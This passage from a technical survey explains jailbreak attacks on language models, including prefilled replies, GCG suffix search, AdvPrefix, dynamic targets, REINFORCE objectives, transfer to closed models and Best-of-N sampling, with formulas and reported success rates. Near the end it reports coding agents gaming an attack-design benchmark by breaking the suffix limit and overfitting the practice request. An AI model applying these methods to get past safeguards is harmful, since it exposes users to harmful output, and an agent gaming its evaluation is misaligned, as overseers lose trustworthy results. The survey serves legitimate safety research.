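Qi and colleagues' prefilled replies were also no longer than those in the training data. Zhang and colleagues tested a Gemma-2-9B model trained in the same way, with 500 tokens of a harmful answer already in place. It refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the original model refused at most 1.3% of the time. They conclude that such training merely moves the point of failure deeper. I think this understates the method's effect, since the model still refused about half the time at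 five times the greatest depth Qi and colleagues trained on, though the results were much weaker than at 40 tokens. Zhang and colleagues also used a strict count, recognising a refusal only if certain phrases appeared within the next 50 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues found that models that no longer refuse still carry a clear internal signal of harm. They inserted the markers that open the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply, then trained a linear classifier on the model's activations at those markers. The classifier separated harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy. Inserting the markers could also restore refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 prefilled tokens, but with the markers inserted it refused more than 95% of the time even after 500. Refusal training may therefore have a shallow effect on the model's words but a deeper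 effect on its internal representations.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the training procedure by presenting preference data, which pairs better replies with worse ones, in stages. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens averaged 9.0 at positions 20 to 100, compared with 3.3 under the standard method.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request and commit to a decision before it replies. The effect of training spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision. The training also makes the reply after the decision more resistant to attack, but an attacker who controls the text of the reply can still change how safe the reply is by overwriting the decision.

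### The standard objective and its assumption

Attacks through the prompt try to make the model write the agreeing words itself. The usual objective fixes a target opening $y^* = (y^*_1, \dots, y^*_k)$, typically "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, and looks for adversarial tokens *a* that minimise its negative log-likelihood:

$$L(a) = -\log P(y^* \mid x, a) = -\sum_{t=1}^{k} \log P(y^*_t \mid x, a, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1})$$

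For the single token "Sure" at probability 0.09, this loss is about 2.4. Adversarial tokens that raised the probability to 0.5 would lower the loss to 0.69, and a probability of 1 would bring it to zero. The best-known method using this objective is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which repeatedly swaps individual adversarial tokens. "Greedy" describes GCG's search, not the decoding rule.

The attacker really wants a full answer and doesn't care how it is worded. An exact objective would add up the probabilities of every reply that the judge would accept, but there are far too many to enumerate. A short opening is cheap to score, and its probability equals the combined probability of all the replies that start with it. Some of those replies are useless to the attacker, however. The chance of success therefore has a lower bound with two factors:

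$$P(\text{success} \mid x, a) \ge P(y^* \mid x, a) \times P(\text{success} \mid x, a, y^*)$$

The standard objective raises only the probability of the opening and assumes that the opening is likely to lead to a full answer. An opening with probability 0.9 that leads to a full answer 15% of the time guarantees a success rate of only 13.5%, while one with probability 0.6 that leads to a full answer 80% of the time guarantees 48%.

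In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption by running GCG against Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 and labelling 800 replies by hand. On each model, roughly 90% of the attacks failed, but the kinds of failure differed. In the main experiment, which used 20-token suffixes, Llama-2 refused outright 72% of the time. Gemma-2 did so only 4% of the time, but 17% of its replies were incomplete and 68% were unfaithful to the request. In the reading club, an incomplete reply might announce the murderer's name and stop, and an unfaithful one might name a character from another novel.

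Attacks that reached a lower loss led to fewer outright refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful replies, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. Zhu and colleagues then prefilled the standard opening, which is equivalent to a loss of zero. This eliminated outright refusals, but success rates were not much higher than those of the GCG attack.

This result may differ from the 42% to 57% that Qi and colleagues obtained with prefilled replies because they supplied the start of an actual harmful answer, not a stock phrase, and used a different judge. The two results are compatible if a model continues in the direction of the text already there and a stock phrase gives it little direction.

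A fixed opening can also be hard to elicit. Llama-3 usually starts its answers with "Here" and seldom with "Sure". When Zhu and colleagues dropped "Sure" from the target and changed nothing else, GCG reached lower losses and succeeded more often. *Dynamic Target Attack* (Xiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the fixed target had a log-probability of −52.6 at the start of the search and had risen only to −39.1 after thousands of steps. A harmful reply sampled from the same model had a log-probability of −36.7 at the start, making it about eight million times as likely as the fixed target was then. These figures are sums over whole texts, so any difference in length would affect the comparison.

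### Choosing openings by what follows them

AdvPrefix keeps the standard objective but chooses the opening separately for each model and request. Uncensored models, typically chat models that someone has altered so that they no longer refuse, supply candidate openings of various lengths. Each candidate then gets two scores, one for each factor in the lower bound:

1. How often does the opening lead to a full answer? The procedure prefills it, samples 25 continuations at temperature 1 and takes the share that the judge accepts.
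2. How likely is the model to produce the opening before the search has improved the prompt?

The scores often conflict, because a longer opening makes a full answer more likely but is itself less probable. The procedure adds the logarithm of the second score to 20 times the logarithm of the first, so halving an opening's share of full answers lowers its total as much as making the opening about a million times ($2^{20}$) less likely. The selection thus gives most weight to what follows the opening, which the standard objective does not measure.

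The search can also accept any of several openings. For a set of openings *S*, it minimises

$$L_S(a) = -\log \sum_{y \in S} P(y \mid x, a)$$

Zhu and colleagues used four openings per request, none of which was the beginning of another, so that no reply counted twice. They tested the method in two settings. In one, they searched for a 40-token suffix to add to the request. In the other, they searched for a whole 40-token prompt from scratch, aiming at a single selected opening. The models replied under greedy decoding.

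| Model | Suffix, standard opening | Suffix, selected openings | Whole prompt, standard opening | Whole prompt, selected opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 26.1% | 37.5% | 42.1% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 16.4% | 70.0% | 14.1% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16.5% | 61.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 9.5% | 53.3% | 7.4% | 51.2% |

The same judge selected the openings and scored the attacks, which could inflate the method's scores, but Zhu and colleagues report that the relative gains held under three other judges. The success rates are also a poor measure of real danger, because none of the replies to GCG contained materially harmful information that was not already available on the internet.

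Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers trained the newer models to recover from the standard opening, and that this training did not carry over to openings it hadn't covered. This is a guess, because they have no access to the training data. *INSEP* (2026) describes a defence that addresses this gap by training the model to refuse even after its reply has begun with an agreeing opening. At every training step, the defence draws an opening at random from a pool of 86 for each harmful request, and testing uses different openings.

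### Targets from the model's own samples

AdvPrefix still fixes its openings before the search begins. The method of Xiu and colleagues draws new ones as it goes, in a loop:

1. Sample 30 replies to the current prompt at a high temperature.
2. Have a judge pick the most harmful reply, and keep its first 20 tokens as the target.
3. Adjust the adversarial suffix for ten steps to make that target more likely.
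4. Sample again with the new suffix, for up to 20 rounds.

The target is always something the model has just written, so it is never as improbable as a stock phrase can be. Sampling thus helps an attacker even if the finished prompt will face greedy decoding or a low temperature, because a rare harmful sample shows the search which wording is within reach. (Beyer and colleagues go further and propose an objective, based on entropy, that needs no target text at all.)

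Xiu and colleagues claim an advantage of more than 15 percentage points over the best existing attacks. Their own results support that only in part. With GPT-4 as the judge, the average success rates over five open-weight models were:

| Requests | Dynamic targets | AdvPrefix | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 82.4% | 63.8% | 67.8% |
| AdvBench | 89.2% | 89.4% | 94.2% |

The method has a clear lead on HarmBench, another standard collection of requests, but no lead on AdvBench, where most of the attacks in the last two columns were already close to the maximum. It was also much faster, taking 3.7 hours for a run of 100 requests, compared with 23.7 for AdvPrefix and 53.6 for GCG, each at its recommended settings.

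It's less clear why the method works. With one sample instead of 30, the judge has nothing to choose between, yet the success rate on Llama-3 was still 90% under one of the automatic judges. So picking the most harmful sample can't be essential, and repeatedly renewing the target may matter more. The search also generates a test reply after each of its 200 steps and stops at the first reply that the judge rates as clearly harmful. If the published figures score that same reply, they are closer to a success rate over up to 200 attempts than to a one-shot success rate.

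The attack can also work against a model whose weights are secret. The attacker samples targets from the hosted model and computes gradients on a smaller open one. With Llama-3-8B as the smaller model, dynamic targets succeeded on 85% of requests to Llama-3-70B, compared with 59% for AdvPrefix. On Kimi-K2, which is less closely related to Llama-3-8B, the two methods performed about equally, at 70% and 72%.

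### Adversarial tokens before or after the request

Most searches place the adversarial tokens after the request, immediately before the reply. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) tested whether this is the best position. They ran GCG on 100 AdvBench requests against five open-weight models, once with the tokens as a suffix and once as a prefix, using the same target openings. They then tried each finished set of tokens on the other side of the request and counted a success if either position worked.

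| Model | Prefix | Suffix | Prefix tokens, either position | Suffix tokens, either position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 45% | 61% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 94% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama-2 7B | 35% | 40% | 36% | 41% |
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 91% | 99% | 97% |

The suffix was clearly better on Mistral, and the prefix was probably better on Qwen. With 100 requests, the differences on DeepSeek and Llama-2 could be due to chance.

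The last two columns are harder to interpret because the attacker gets two tries instead of one. Under sampling, a second try could add successes even with the tokens left in place, and Eddoubi and colleagues report no control for this. A calculation can partly replace that control. If one try succeeds on a share *s* of requests, a second try under identical conditions can raise the total to at most about $1 - (1-s)^2$. This limit is 97% for the prefix on Vicuna, so the observed 99% is hardly evidence that moving the tokens helped.

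The evidence is stronger where the tokens came from a different model. Eddoubi and colleagues took suffixes optimised on Llama-2 and sent them unchanged to Vicuna, where they succeeded on 24% of requests. The figure rose to 73% when they counted success with the tokens either before or after the request. A second try in the original position could have raised the total to only about 42%, so moving the tokens in front of the request made a real difference. A test of the original position alone would have missed about two thirds of the requests on which the attack could succeed.

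## Automated search for adversarial prompts

A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take about 10⁹⁰ forms, far too many to try. Search programs instead start from some text, propose small changes, and keep the ones that bring the model closer to the attacker's goal. How they measure progress depends on the attacker's access:

- Gradients estimate the effect of every possible token swap before the attacker tries any of them.
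- Log-probabilities show how much a change helped, but only after the attacker has tried it.
- Reply text shows whether the model refused, and a judge can rate how close the answer came.

Most searches of the first two kinds try to raise the log-probability of a target opening.

### Tokens have no in-between values

The standard gradient search is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Gradients normally guide small changes to continuous quantities, such as a pixel's brightness in an attack on an image classifier, but words are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts.

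An attacker with the weights can get around this for a while. The model represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the token's own place and zeros everywhere else. The attacker can instead feed in a mixture, such as 0.4 of "lamp", 0.35 of "river" and 0.25 of "coat", and adjust the proportions smoothly. But the finished prompt must consist of real tokens, and rounding this mixture to "lamp" discards 60% of it. Hu, Yu and colleagues found in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* that the loss rises sharply after such rounding. In Zou and colleagues' tests, two earlier methods that optimised continuous stand-ins for tokens never made Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B produce an exact target string, while GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B.

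Hu and colleagues narrow the mixtures gradually. They count the target tokens that the model does not yet rank first, and if there are *m* of them, each position may mix about $e^m$ tokens. When *m* is three, that allows about 20 tokens. When *m* is zero, it allows one, so rounding to a single token changes little. Greedy decoding would emit the whole target exactly when *m* is zero. On Llama-2-7B, this method succeeded on 96% of AdvBench requests, compared with 54% for GCG with a similar amount of compute.

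### One step of Greedy Coordinate Gradient

GCG keeps real tokens in the prompt throughout and uses the gradient only to decide which swaps to test. Write *L* for the loss, the negative log-probability of the target opening. For each position *i* in the suffix and each token *b* in the vocabulary, the gradient supplies a number $g_i(b)$. If the current token at that position is *a*, the estimated loss after swapping it for *b* is

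$$L_{\text{new}} \approx L_{\text{now}} + g_i(b) - g_i(a)$$

One forward and one backward pass through the model yield these estimates for all 640,000 combinations of position and token in a 20-token suffix. Each step then runs as follows:

1. At every position, shortlist the tokens with the most negative gradients.
2. Draw a batch of candidate suffixes at random, each of which makes one swap from the shortlists.
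3. Run the model on every candidate and compute its true loss.
4. Continue from the candidate with the lowest loss.

Suppose prompts to a toy model may contain only the words "cloud", "spoon", "lamp", "river" and "coat", and the attacker wants the reply "umbrella". The two adjustable words are currently "spoon lamp", which give "umbrella" a probability of 0.05 and so a loss of 3.00. There are eight possible swaps, and the gradient shortlists two for each position:

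| Swap | Loss estimated from the gradient | True loss | Probability of "umbrella" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "spoon" to "cloud" | 1.40 | 2.30 | 0.10 |
| "spoon" to "river" | 2.10 | 3.22 | 0.04 |
| "lamp" to "coat" | 1.80 | 1.61 | 0.20 |
| "lamp" to "cloud" | 2.30 | 2.53 | 0.08 |

The first swap has the best estimate, but the third has the lowest true loss, so the search continues from "spoon coat". The second swap was estimated to lower the loss but would have raised it. These errors occur because a gradient describes the loss close to the current point, whereas a swap replaces one token with another. The estimates are good enough to discard most of the vocabulary but not to choose the best swap, so GCG runs the model on the candidates. It also needs new gradients at the next step, since "cloud" may have a different effect beside "coat" than beside "lamp".

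A single swap rarely produces the target opening, so the search has to accumulate small gains by starting each step from the best candidate of the previous step. The word "greedy" in the name refers to this choice. But the search chooses only among the new candidates, so the loss can rise if all of them are worse than the current suffix, as Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) point out in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*.

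GCG's closest predecessor, AutoPrompt, also ranked swaps by gradient, but it chose one position in advance and tested swaps only there. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of candidates per step and found that considering every position raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B from 45% to 56% for individual requests and from 3% to 57% for exact target strings.

A search that changes one token at a time can get stuck when no single swap helps but two together would. In *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Jia, Pang and colleagues (2025) therefore merge the best single swaps one after another and score each combination. Against Llama-2-7B, this raised the success rate from 54% to 72% and cut the total running time from 38 hours to 32. For hard requests, they also start the search from a suffix that worked on an easier one.

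Another approach is to occasionally accept a worse suffix. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the search its own temperature, so that it samples tokens and candidate suffixes from softmax probabilities instead of always taking the best. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the share of replies without refusal phrases from 69% to 74%, but the share that GPT-4o judged harmful did not change beyond the margin of error.

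### Searches that use log-probabilities

An attacker can search without gradients by changing the suffix at random and checking the target's log-probability. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, change a few neighbouring tokens at a time and accept the change only if the first target token becomes more probable. Unlike GCG, this search can never move to a worse suffix. It needs many more random guesses but much less memory, because it doesn't use a backward pass.

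Their attack also used a hand-written set of instructions around the request and a starting suffix taken from an easier request. On Llama-2-7B, the instructions alone succeeded on none of 50 requests. Adding random search raised the success rate to 50%, and adding the starting suffix raised it to 100%. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the instructions alone reached 100% without random search, though Andriushchenko and colleagues had also used log-probabilities to choose the instructions. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024.

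A provider can withhold or restrict the log-probabilities that guide the search. Claude models did not return them, so Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked those models with prefilled replies or prompts found on other models. Two earlier attacks relied on a feature of OpenAI's interface that let customers bias particular tokens. They stopped working when OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the reported log-probabilities.

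BEAST, which Sadasivan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses beam search to build an adversarial prompt suffix from left to right. For each of several partial suffixes, it samples possible next tokens from the model's probabilities, scores each extended suffix by the log-probability of the target, and keeps the best few. This sampling tends to make the suffix more readable than one from GCG. BEAST never revises a token after adding it, which makes the method fast but prevents it from correcting early mistakes.

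AutoDAN, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a genetic algorithm that works on whole sentences. It starts from a hand-written jailbreak and maintains a population of variants. Variants that score well survive and exchange parts, and random changes add new material. Jia and colleagues describe the algorithm as hierarchical, and it is meant to preserve the meaning of the text. Readability matters to an attacker because a filter can easily flag the random-looking strings that GCG produces. The score comes from the target's log-probability, so the search needs no gradients, but it does need more than the reply text.

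### Searches that use only the reply

PAIR, which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the token search with a second language model. This attacking model writes a prompt, receives the target's reply and a judge's score, and revises the prompt based on its interpretation of what went wrong. GCG instead uses a numerical estimate to choose its revisions. Tree of Attacks with Pruning extends PAIR by following several lines of revision and dropping the unpromising ones.

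Early searches that lacked numerical signals did much worse on Llama-2-7B than GCG, which used them. Andriushchenko and colleagues list published success rates of 10% for PAIR, 4% for its tree version and 54% for GCG. Another method fine-tuned a model to rephrase requests persuasively and reached 92% on the same target with ten restarts, but 46% with one. The attacking models of 2023 were also far weaker than current ones, so PAIR's low rate is weak evidence of how well the same loop would work today.

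All these methods start a new search for each request or set of requests. A learned suffix generator is a language model trained to write an adversarial suffix for any request, so most of the computation happens in advance, during training. AmpleGCG learns the distribution of successful suffixes, while AdvPrompter alternates between searching for strong suffixes and training the generator on them. Both are designed to produce a new suffix in the time it takes to generate a few words.

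Basani and Zhang (2024), in *GASP*, adapt this approach to targets that return only text. They first train a generator on suffixes from an uncensored model, then repeat three steps:

1. The generator writes several suffixes for a request, and the software represents each as a vector.
2. A statistical model predicts which suffixes are promising or still uncertain, and the software tests only those on the target. A judge model scores the replies on 21 criteria, and the scores improve the predictions.
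3. Further training makes the generator favour the suffixes that scored well.

The second step, Bayesian optimisation, always returns one of the suffixes the generator has already written. It saves queries to the target, but new suffixes have to come from the retrained generator.

### Rewarding whole replies

The target-opening objective scores the first words and hopes that the rest will follow. Geisler and colleagues instead maximise the expected score that a judge gives to complete replies. If *R*(*y*) is the judge's score for reply *y*, between 0 and 1, the goal is to choose adversarial tokens *a* that maximise

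$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x, a)}\,[R(y)]$$

With a well-calibrated judge, this is the probability that a sampled reply is harmful. An attacker can't differentiate it directly, because sampling picks separate tokens and the judge sees only the result. REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, solves this with the identity

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\, \nabla \log P(y \mid x, a)\big]$$

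The right-hand side needs only sampled replies, their scores, and gradients of their log-probabilities, which GCG can already use. To reduce noise, Geisler and colleagues subtract from each reply's score the average score of the others. If one of four replies scores 1 and the rest score 0, the first gets a weight of +1 and each of the others gets −1/3. The search then looks for swaps that make the first reply more likely and the others less likely. If all the replies had the same score, every weight would be zero, so they adjust the subtracted average slightly to let the search continue.

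Estimating the expectation well would take many samples per step, which requires a lot of compute, so the method uses up to four replies: a standard opening, a random sample, the greedy reply, and the most likely harmful reply seen so far. On 200 HarmBench requests, with all other settings unchanged, it raised GCG's success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama-3-8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama-2-7B. The same judge supplied the scores during the search and counted the final successes, which favours the new objective over the old one.

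Adding only a random sample to the standard opening did not help. Success on Llama-3-8B rose to 56% once the search also retained harmful samples, and to 73% once it included the greedy reply. In one attack that Geisler and colleagues traced, a random sample turned harmful at step 7 and the greedy reply at step 17. The final test used only greedy replies, so the published rates don't measure the success rate of sampled replies, which the objective is supposed to maximise.

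Geisler and colleagues also replaced the gradient shortlist with random swaps, using the new objective to choose among them. This version still beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. The gradient helped, but the new objective mattered more.

The new objective also makes the defence known as circuit breakers look less effective. Circuit breakers are a form of training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Against a Llama-3-8B model with this defence, ordinary GCG succeeded on 2% of requests and the REINFORCE version on 23%. The 50% reported in the abstract covers only requests on which an attack on the undefended model had already succeeded, and the search started from the harmful replies found in that earlier attack.

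### Transfer to other models

GCG needs gradients, so it can reach a closed model only if a prompt found on an open model also works there. To make this more likely, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 requests and several open models and searched for one suffix that lowered the total. They then tried the results on 388 new requests to commercial models of 2023:

| Adversarial tokens | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
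|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix found on Vicuna models (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix found on Vicuna and Guanaco models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Success with any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row counts repeated attempts, but more of them for PaLM-2 than for the other models. Zou and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for the GPT and Claude models and took one reply per suffix. They sampled PaLM-2 at temperature 0.9 and counted a success if any of eight replies complied. PaLM-2's 66% may be based on up to 32 replies per request, compared with at most four for the others.

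Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, which Zou and colleagues suggest may explain the attack's high success rates on GPT models. They also found that too much optimisation hurt transfer. In the run on four models, success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then declined, but the loss on the open models showed no such reversal. The later swaps apparently exploited quirks of the open models.

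*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this overfitting to the target opening. Forcing a model to begin with a fixed phrase that the prompt never mentions may require tokens that work only on that model. The search also penalises trivial differences later in the target, such as an extra line break or bold type, though formatting varies between models. Yang and colleagues therefore state the desired opening in the prompt and compute the loss on only its first few tokens.

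With Llama-3-8B as the source, their change raised the average transfer rate over seven other models from 18.4% to 50.3%. The average conceals large differences:

| Target model | Ordinary target | Stated opening, first tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 17.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8% | 72.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 24.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.2% | 21.0% |
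| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3% | 10.7% |

Most of the improvement came on models with weak defences, and almost all of it came from stating the opening, which alone raised the average to 44.8%. Shortening the loss without stating the opening lowered the average to 14.1%.

It is unclear how much the search contributes, because asking a model to begin its answer in a certain way can jailbreak it without any search. In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues didn't test this request without the searched tokens. Zou and colleagues tried a similar request alone in 2023, and it succeeded 5.7% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 13.1% on GPT-4. If those rates carried over, the request alone could not explain the 72% on GPT-3.5 but could explain the whole result on GPT-4. This comparison is only suggestive because the model versions, requests and judges differed.

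Xiu and colleagues' results on Kimi-K2 show that adversarial prompts can still transfer to newer models. But their search sampled its targets from Kimi-K2 itself, so it used more information about the attacked model than blind transfer would.

### Larger models

In September 2025, Tan and colleagues re-evaluated GCG on three open-weight models, using the ordinary target opening. GPT-4o judged the attack successful on 62.6% of AdvBench requests to a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% to a Llama model with 1 billion, and 4.0% to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. On requests for harmful code, the rates were 66.1%, 63.4% and 12.3%. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist the attack better, probably because their loss is harder to optimise.

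Their experiment can't isolate the effect of model size, because the three models come from different developers with different safety training, and only gpt-oss-20B is a reasoning model. The search also scored only about 20,000 candidates per attack, less than a tenth of the 256,000 in Zou and colleagues' standard run, so a longer search might have found suffixes that this one missed.

The evidence that larger models are harder to attack is weaker within a single family. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, although a rate that high would hide any difference in how hard the models were to attack.

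### Search algorithms written by agents

Language-model agents designed the strongest recent gradient searches. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents 33 published attack methods, a program for testing them, and a fixed computing budget per test. The agents repeatedly read the earlier results, wrote a new search algorithm, and tested it. In PAIR, by contrast, a language model writes the adversarial prompt itself.

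In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 developed algorithms to make gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, an OpenAI safety classifier, label harmful requests as safe. Claude worked with a single request, and the researchers tested the algorithms on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using greedy decoding. The best existing method succeeded on 47.5% of the test requests. Two independent runs of Claude produced algorithms that succeeded on 75% and 80%.

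This model has the same number of parameters as the gpt-oss model on which Tan and colleagues measured 4%, and OpenAI built both. But the tasks are very different. Forcing a classifier to output a short label is probably easier than making a chat model write a full harmful answer, so the gap between 4% and 80% does not measure progress in search.

The second experiment tested whether the algorithms would work on a new model and task. The agents developed them on three small models, which the attacks had to make output sequences of ten random tokens. Such sequences have no meaning to exploit, so only a better search can help. The researchers then applied the algorithms to Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that a model processes. The attack had to make the model output one fixed word instead of following the user's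 instructions. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best algorithms from Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing method with automatically tuned settings.

The algorithm carried over to Meta-SecAlign, but it still computed gradients and searched for new suffixes on that model, so the result doesn't show that a finished prompt would work on a model with secret weights. The researchers describe the potential for misuse as limited for this reason. The experiment also gives little evidence that size protects a model. The same two agents' algorithms succeeded less often on the 8-billion-parameter version, at 84% and 92%. The search on the larger model was given ten times as much compute, but each evaluation of that model also takes about nine times as much.

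The agents mostly recombined published ideas and tuned their settings. Claude's best algorithm on random targets combined Hu and colleagues' gradually narrowing mixtures with another attack's method of rescaling gradients. Claude did much worse without the full library. When it started with GCG alone, even with internet access, its best loss on one of the practice models was 2.12, compared with 0.12. The few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when a search gets stuck, such as changing some tokens at random after a period without improvement and then resuming.

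Some of the apparent progress came from cheating. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began to lengthen the suffix beyond the limit, try many random seeds, and start each search from the previous best answer. These changes reduced the loss on the practice request but did not help on the others. GPT-5.5 exploited the fact that the suffix was longer than the random target by placing the target inside the prompt. That variant had the lowest loss of any agent's variant on the random-token task, but it did worse than the best tuned existing method on Meta-SecAlign.

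## Repeated sampling and rare outputs

Attackers can search for adversarial prompts that make a harmful reply more probable. They can also accept a low probability and query the model many times. Repeating a fixed prompt gains almost nothing under greedy decoding, but under sampling a reply with a small probability will eventually appear.

### Success within N attempts

Let *p* be the probability that one reply to a prompt succeeds. If attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of the others, all *N* attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

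$$P(\text{success within } N) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

A prompt with *p* = 0.018 rarely succeeds in a one-shot test, but an attacker who tries it 200 times has about a 97% chance of at least one success. All 200 attempts fail with probability $0.982^{200}$, or about 0.026. When *p* is small, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is close to $1 - e^{-Np}$, which depends only on the product of *N* and *p*. A prompt with a tenth of the success rate therefore needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance. A product of 0.7 gives about a 50% chance of success, and a product of 3 gives about 95%.

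Attempts with a fixed prompt are independent if the server draws fresh random numbers for each reply and nothing else changes. The attacker must start a new conversation each time, because an earlier refusal would otherwise become part of the input and alter *p*. A server that reuses the same seed for the same input would return the same reply in all 200 attempts.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Depth, Not Breadth* that they mistook repeats of one attempt for independent attempts in their own tests. They had sent a fixed prompt 100 times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so the replies, though genuine, differed only through the effects of batching. As a check, they recommend dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of attempts. The result should be close to 1 under sampling, though a filter that blocks every attempt with the same message also lowers it. A high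 value doesn't prove independence, because replies can give the same verdict in different words.

### One average, different risks

A test usually covers many requests, each with its own probability $p_i$. For *K* requests, success within *N* attempts is the average

$$S_N = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big[1 - (1-p_i)^N\big]$$

The one-shot success rate is the average of the $p_i$, and it does not determine $S_N$. Consider two models with a one-shot rate of 1%:

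| Probabilities behind the 1% | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has *p* = 0.01 | 1% | 63% |
| 1% of requests have *p* = 1, the rest have *p* = 0 | 1% | 1% |

If an attack succeeds on 1% of prompts with one attempt each, it could succeed on anywhere from 1% to 63% of them with 100 attempts each. Greedy decoding with fixed prompts always gives the 1% figure, apart from rounding differences, because each prompt either works every time or never works.

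### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The best-known attack based on repetition is Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Hughes, Price and colleagues introduced in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). The attacker makes small random changes to a request, such as altering its capitalisation, while keeping it readable. The attacker samples one reply, has a judge score it, and tries again with new random changes until a reply succeeds or the attempts run out. The attacker needs only the reply text and, unlike in the searches in the previous section, does not use failed attempts to guide later ones.

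Hughes and colleagues tried each of 159 HarmBench requests up to 10,000 times at temperature 1, and checked by hand the replies that the judge had flagged. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single attempt with the unaltered request succeeded on 0.6% of requests to Claude and none to Gemini. With 100 attempts, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests to Claude. These models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

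The random changes to the prompt mattered as well as the repetition. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 varied prompts succeeded on 24% of requests, about 3.5 times the rate for 500 replies to the unchanged request. The changes also made the attack work under greedy decoding, since each new prompt can get a new reply. Switching from temperature 1 to temperature 0 lowered success by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

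Hughes and colleagues attribute the benefit to the extra variance that the changes add. The formula suggests a more precise explanation. If the attacker samples one reply per variant, every attempt succeeds with the same probability $\bar{p}$, the average of *p* over all variants. All *N* attempts then fail with probability $(1-\bar{p})^N$, however much *p* differs between variants. The changes therefore help only if they raise this average above the *p* of the original request.

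Differences between variants matter when an attacker samples the same variant more than once. Suppose each reply has a 4% chance of success for half the variants and no chance for the other half. Taking one reply to each of 100 variants succeeds at least once 87% of the time, but taking 100 replies to one randomly chosen variant does so only 49% of the time. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, studied new variants and repeated replies together and found that the first few extra replies to a variant helped about as much as new variants, while later ones helped less. Repeating a variant therefore makes sense only where it takes less effort than making a new one.

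A prompt that succeeds once in a repeated-sampling attack often fails the next time. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts another 100 times at temperature 1, the prompts worked between 15% and 46% of the time, depending on the model. At temperature 0, each prompt tended to work either almost every time or almost never.

### The fitted power law

Hughes and colleagues found that success within *N* attempts, written $S_N$, roughly followed a power law:

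$$-\log S_N = a N^{-b}$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and the attack. With illustrative values of *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.3, the success rate would be 5% after one attempt, 47% after 100 and 83% after 10,000. At this value of *b*, each tenfold increase in *N* halves the left-hand side. Predictions of success after 10,000 attempts, made from the first 1,000 using a curve of this form, had an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. They were consistently too low for models on which the attack eventually did very well.

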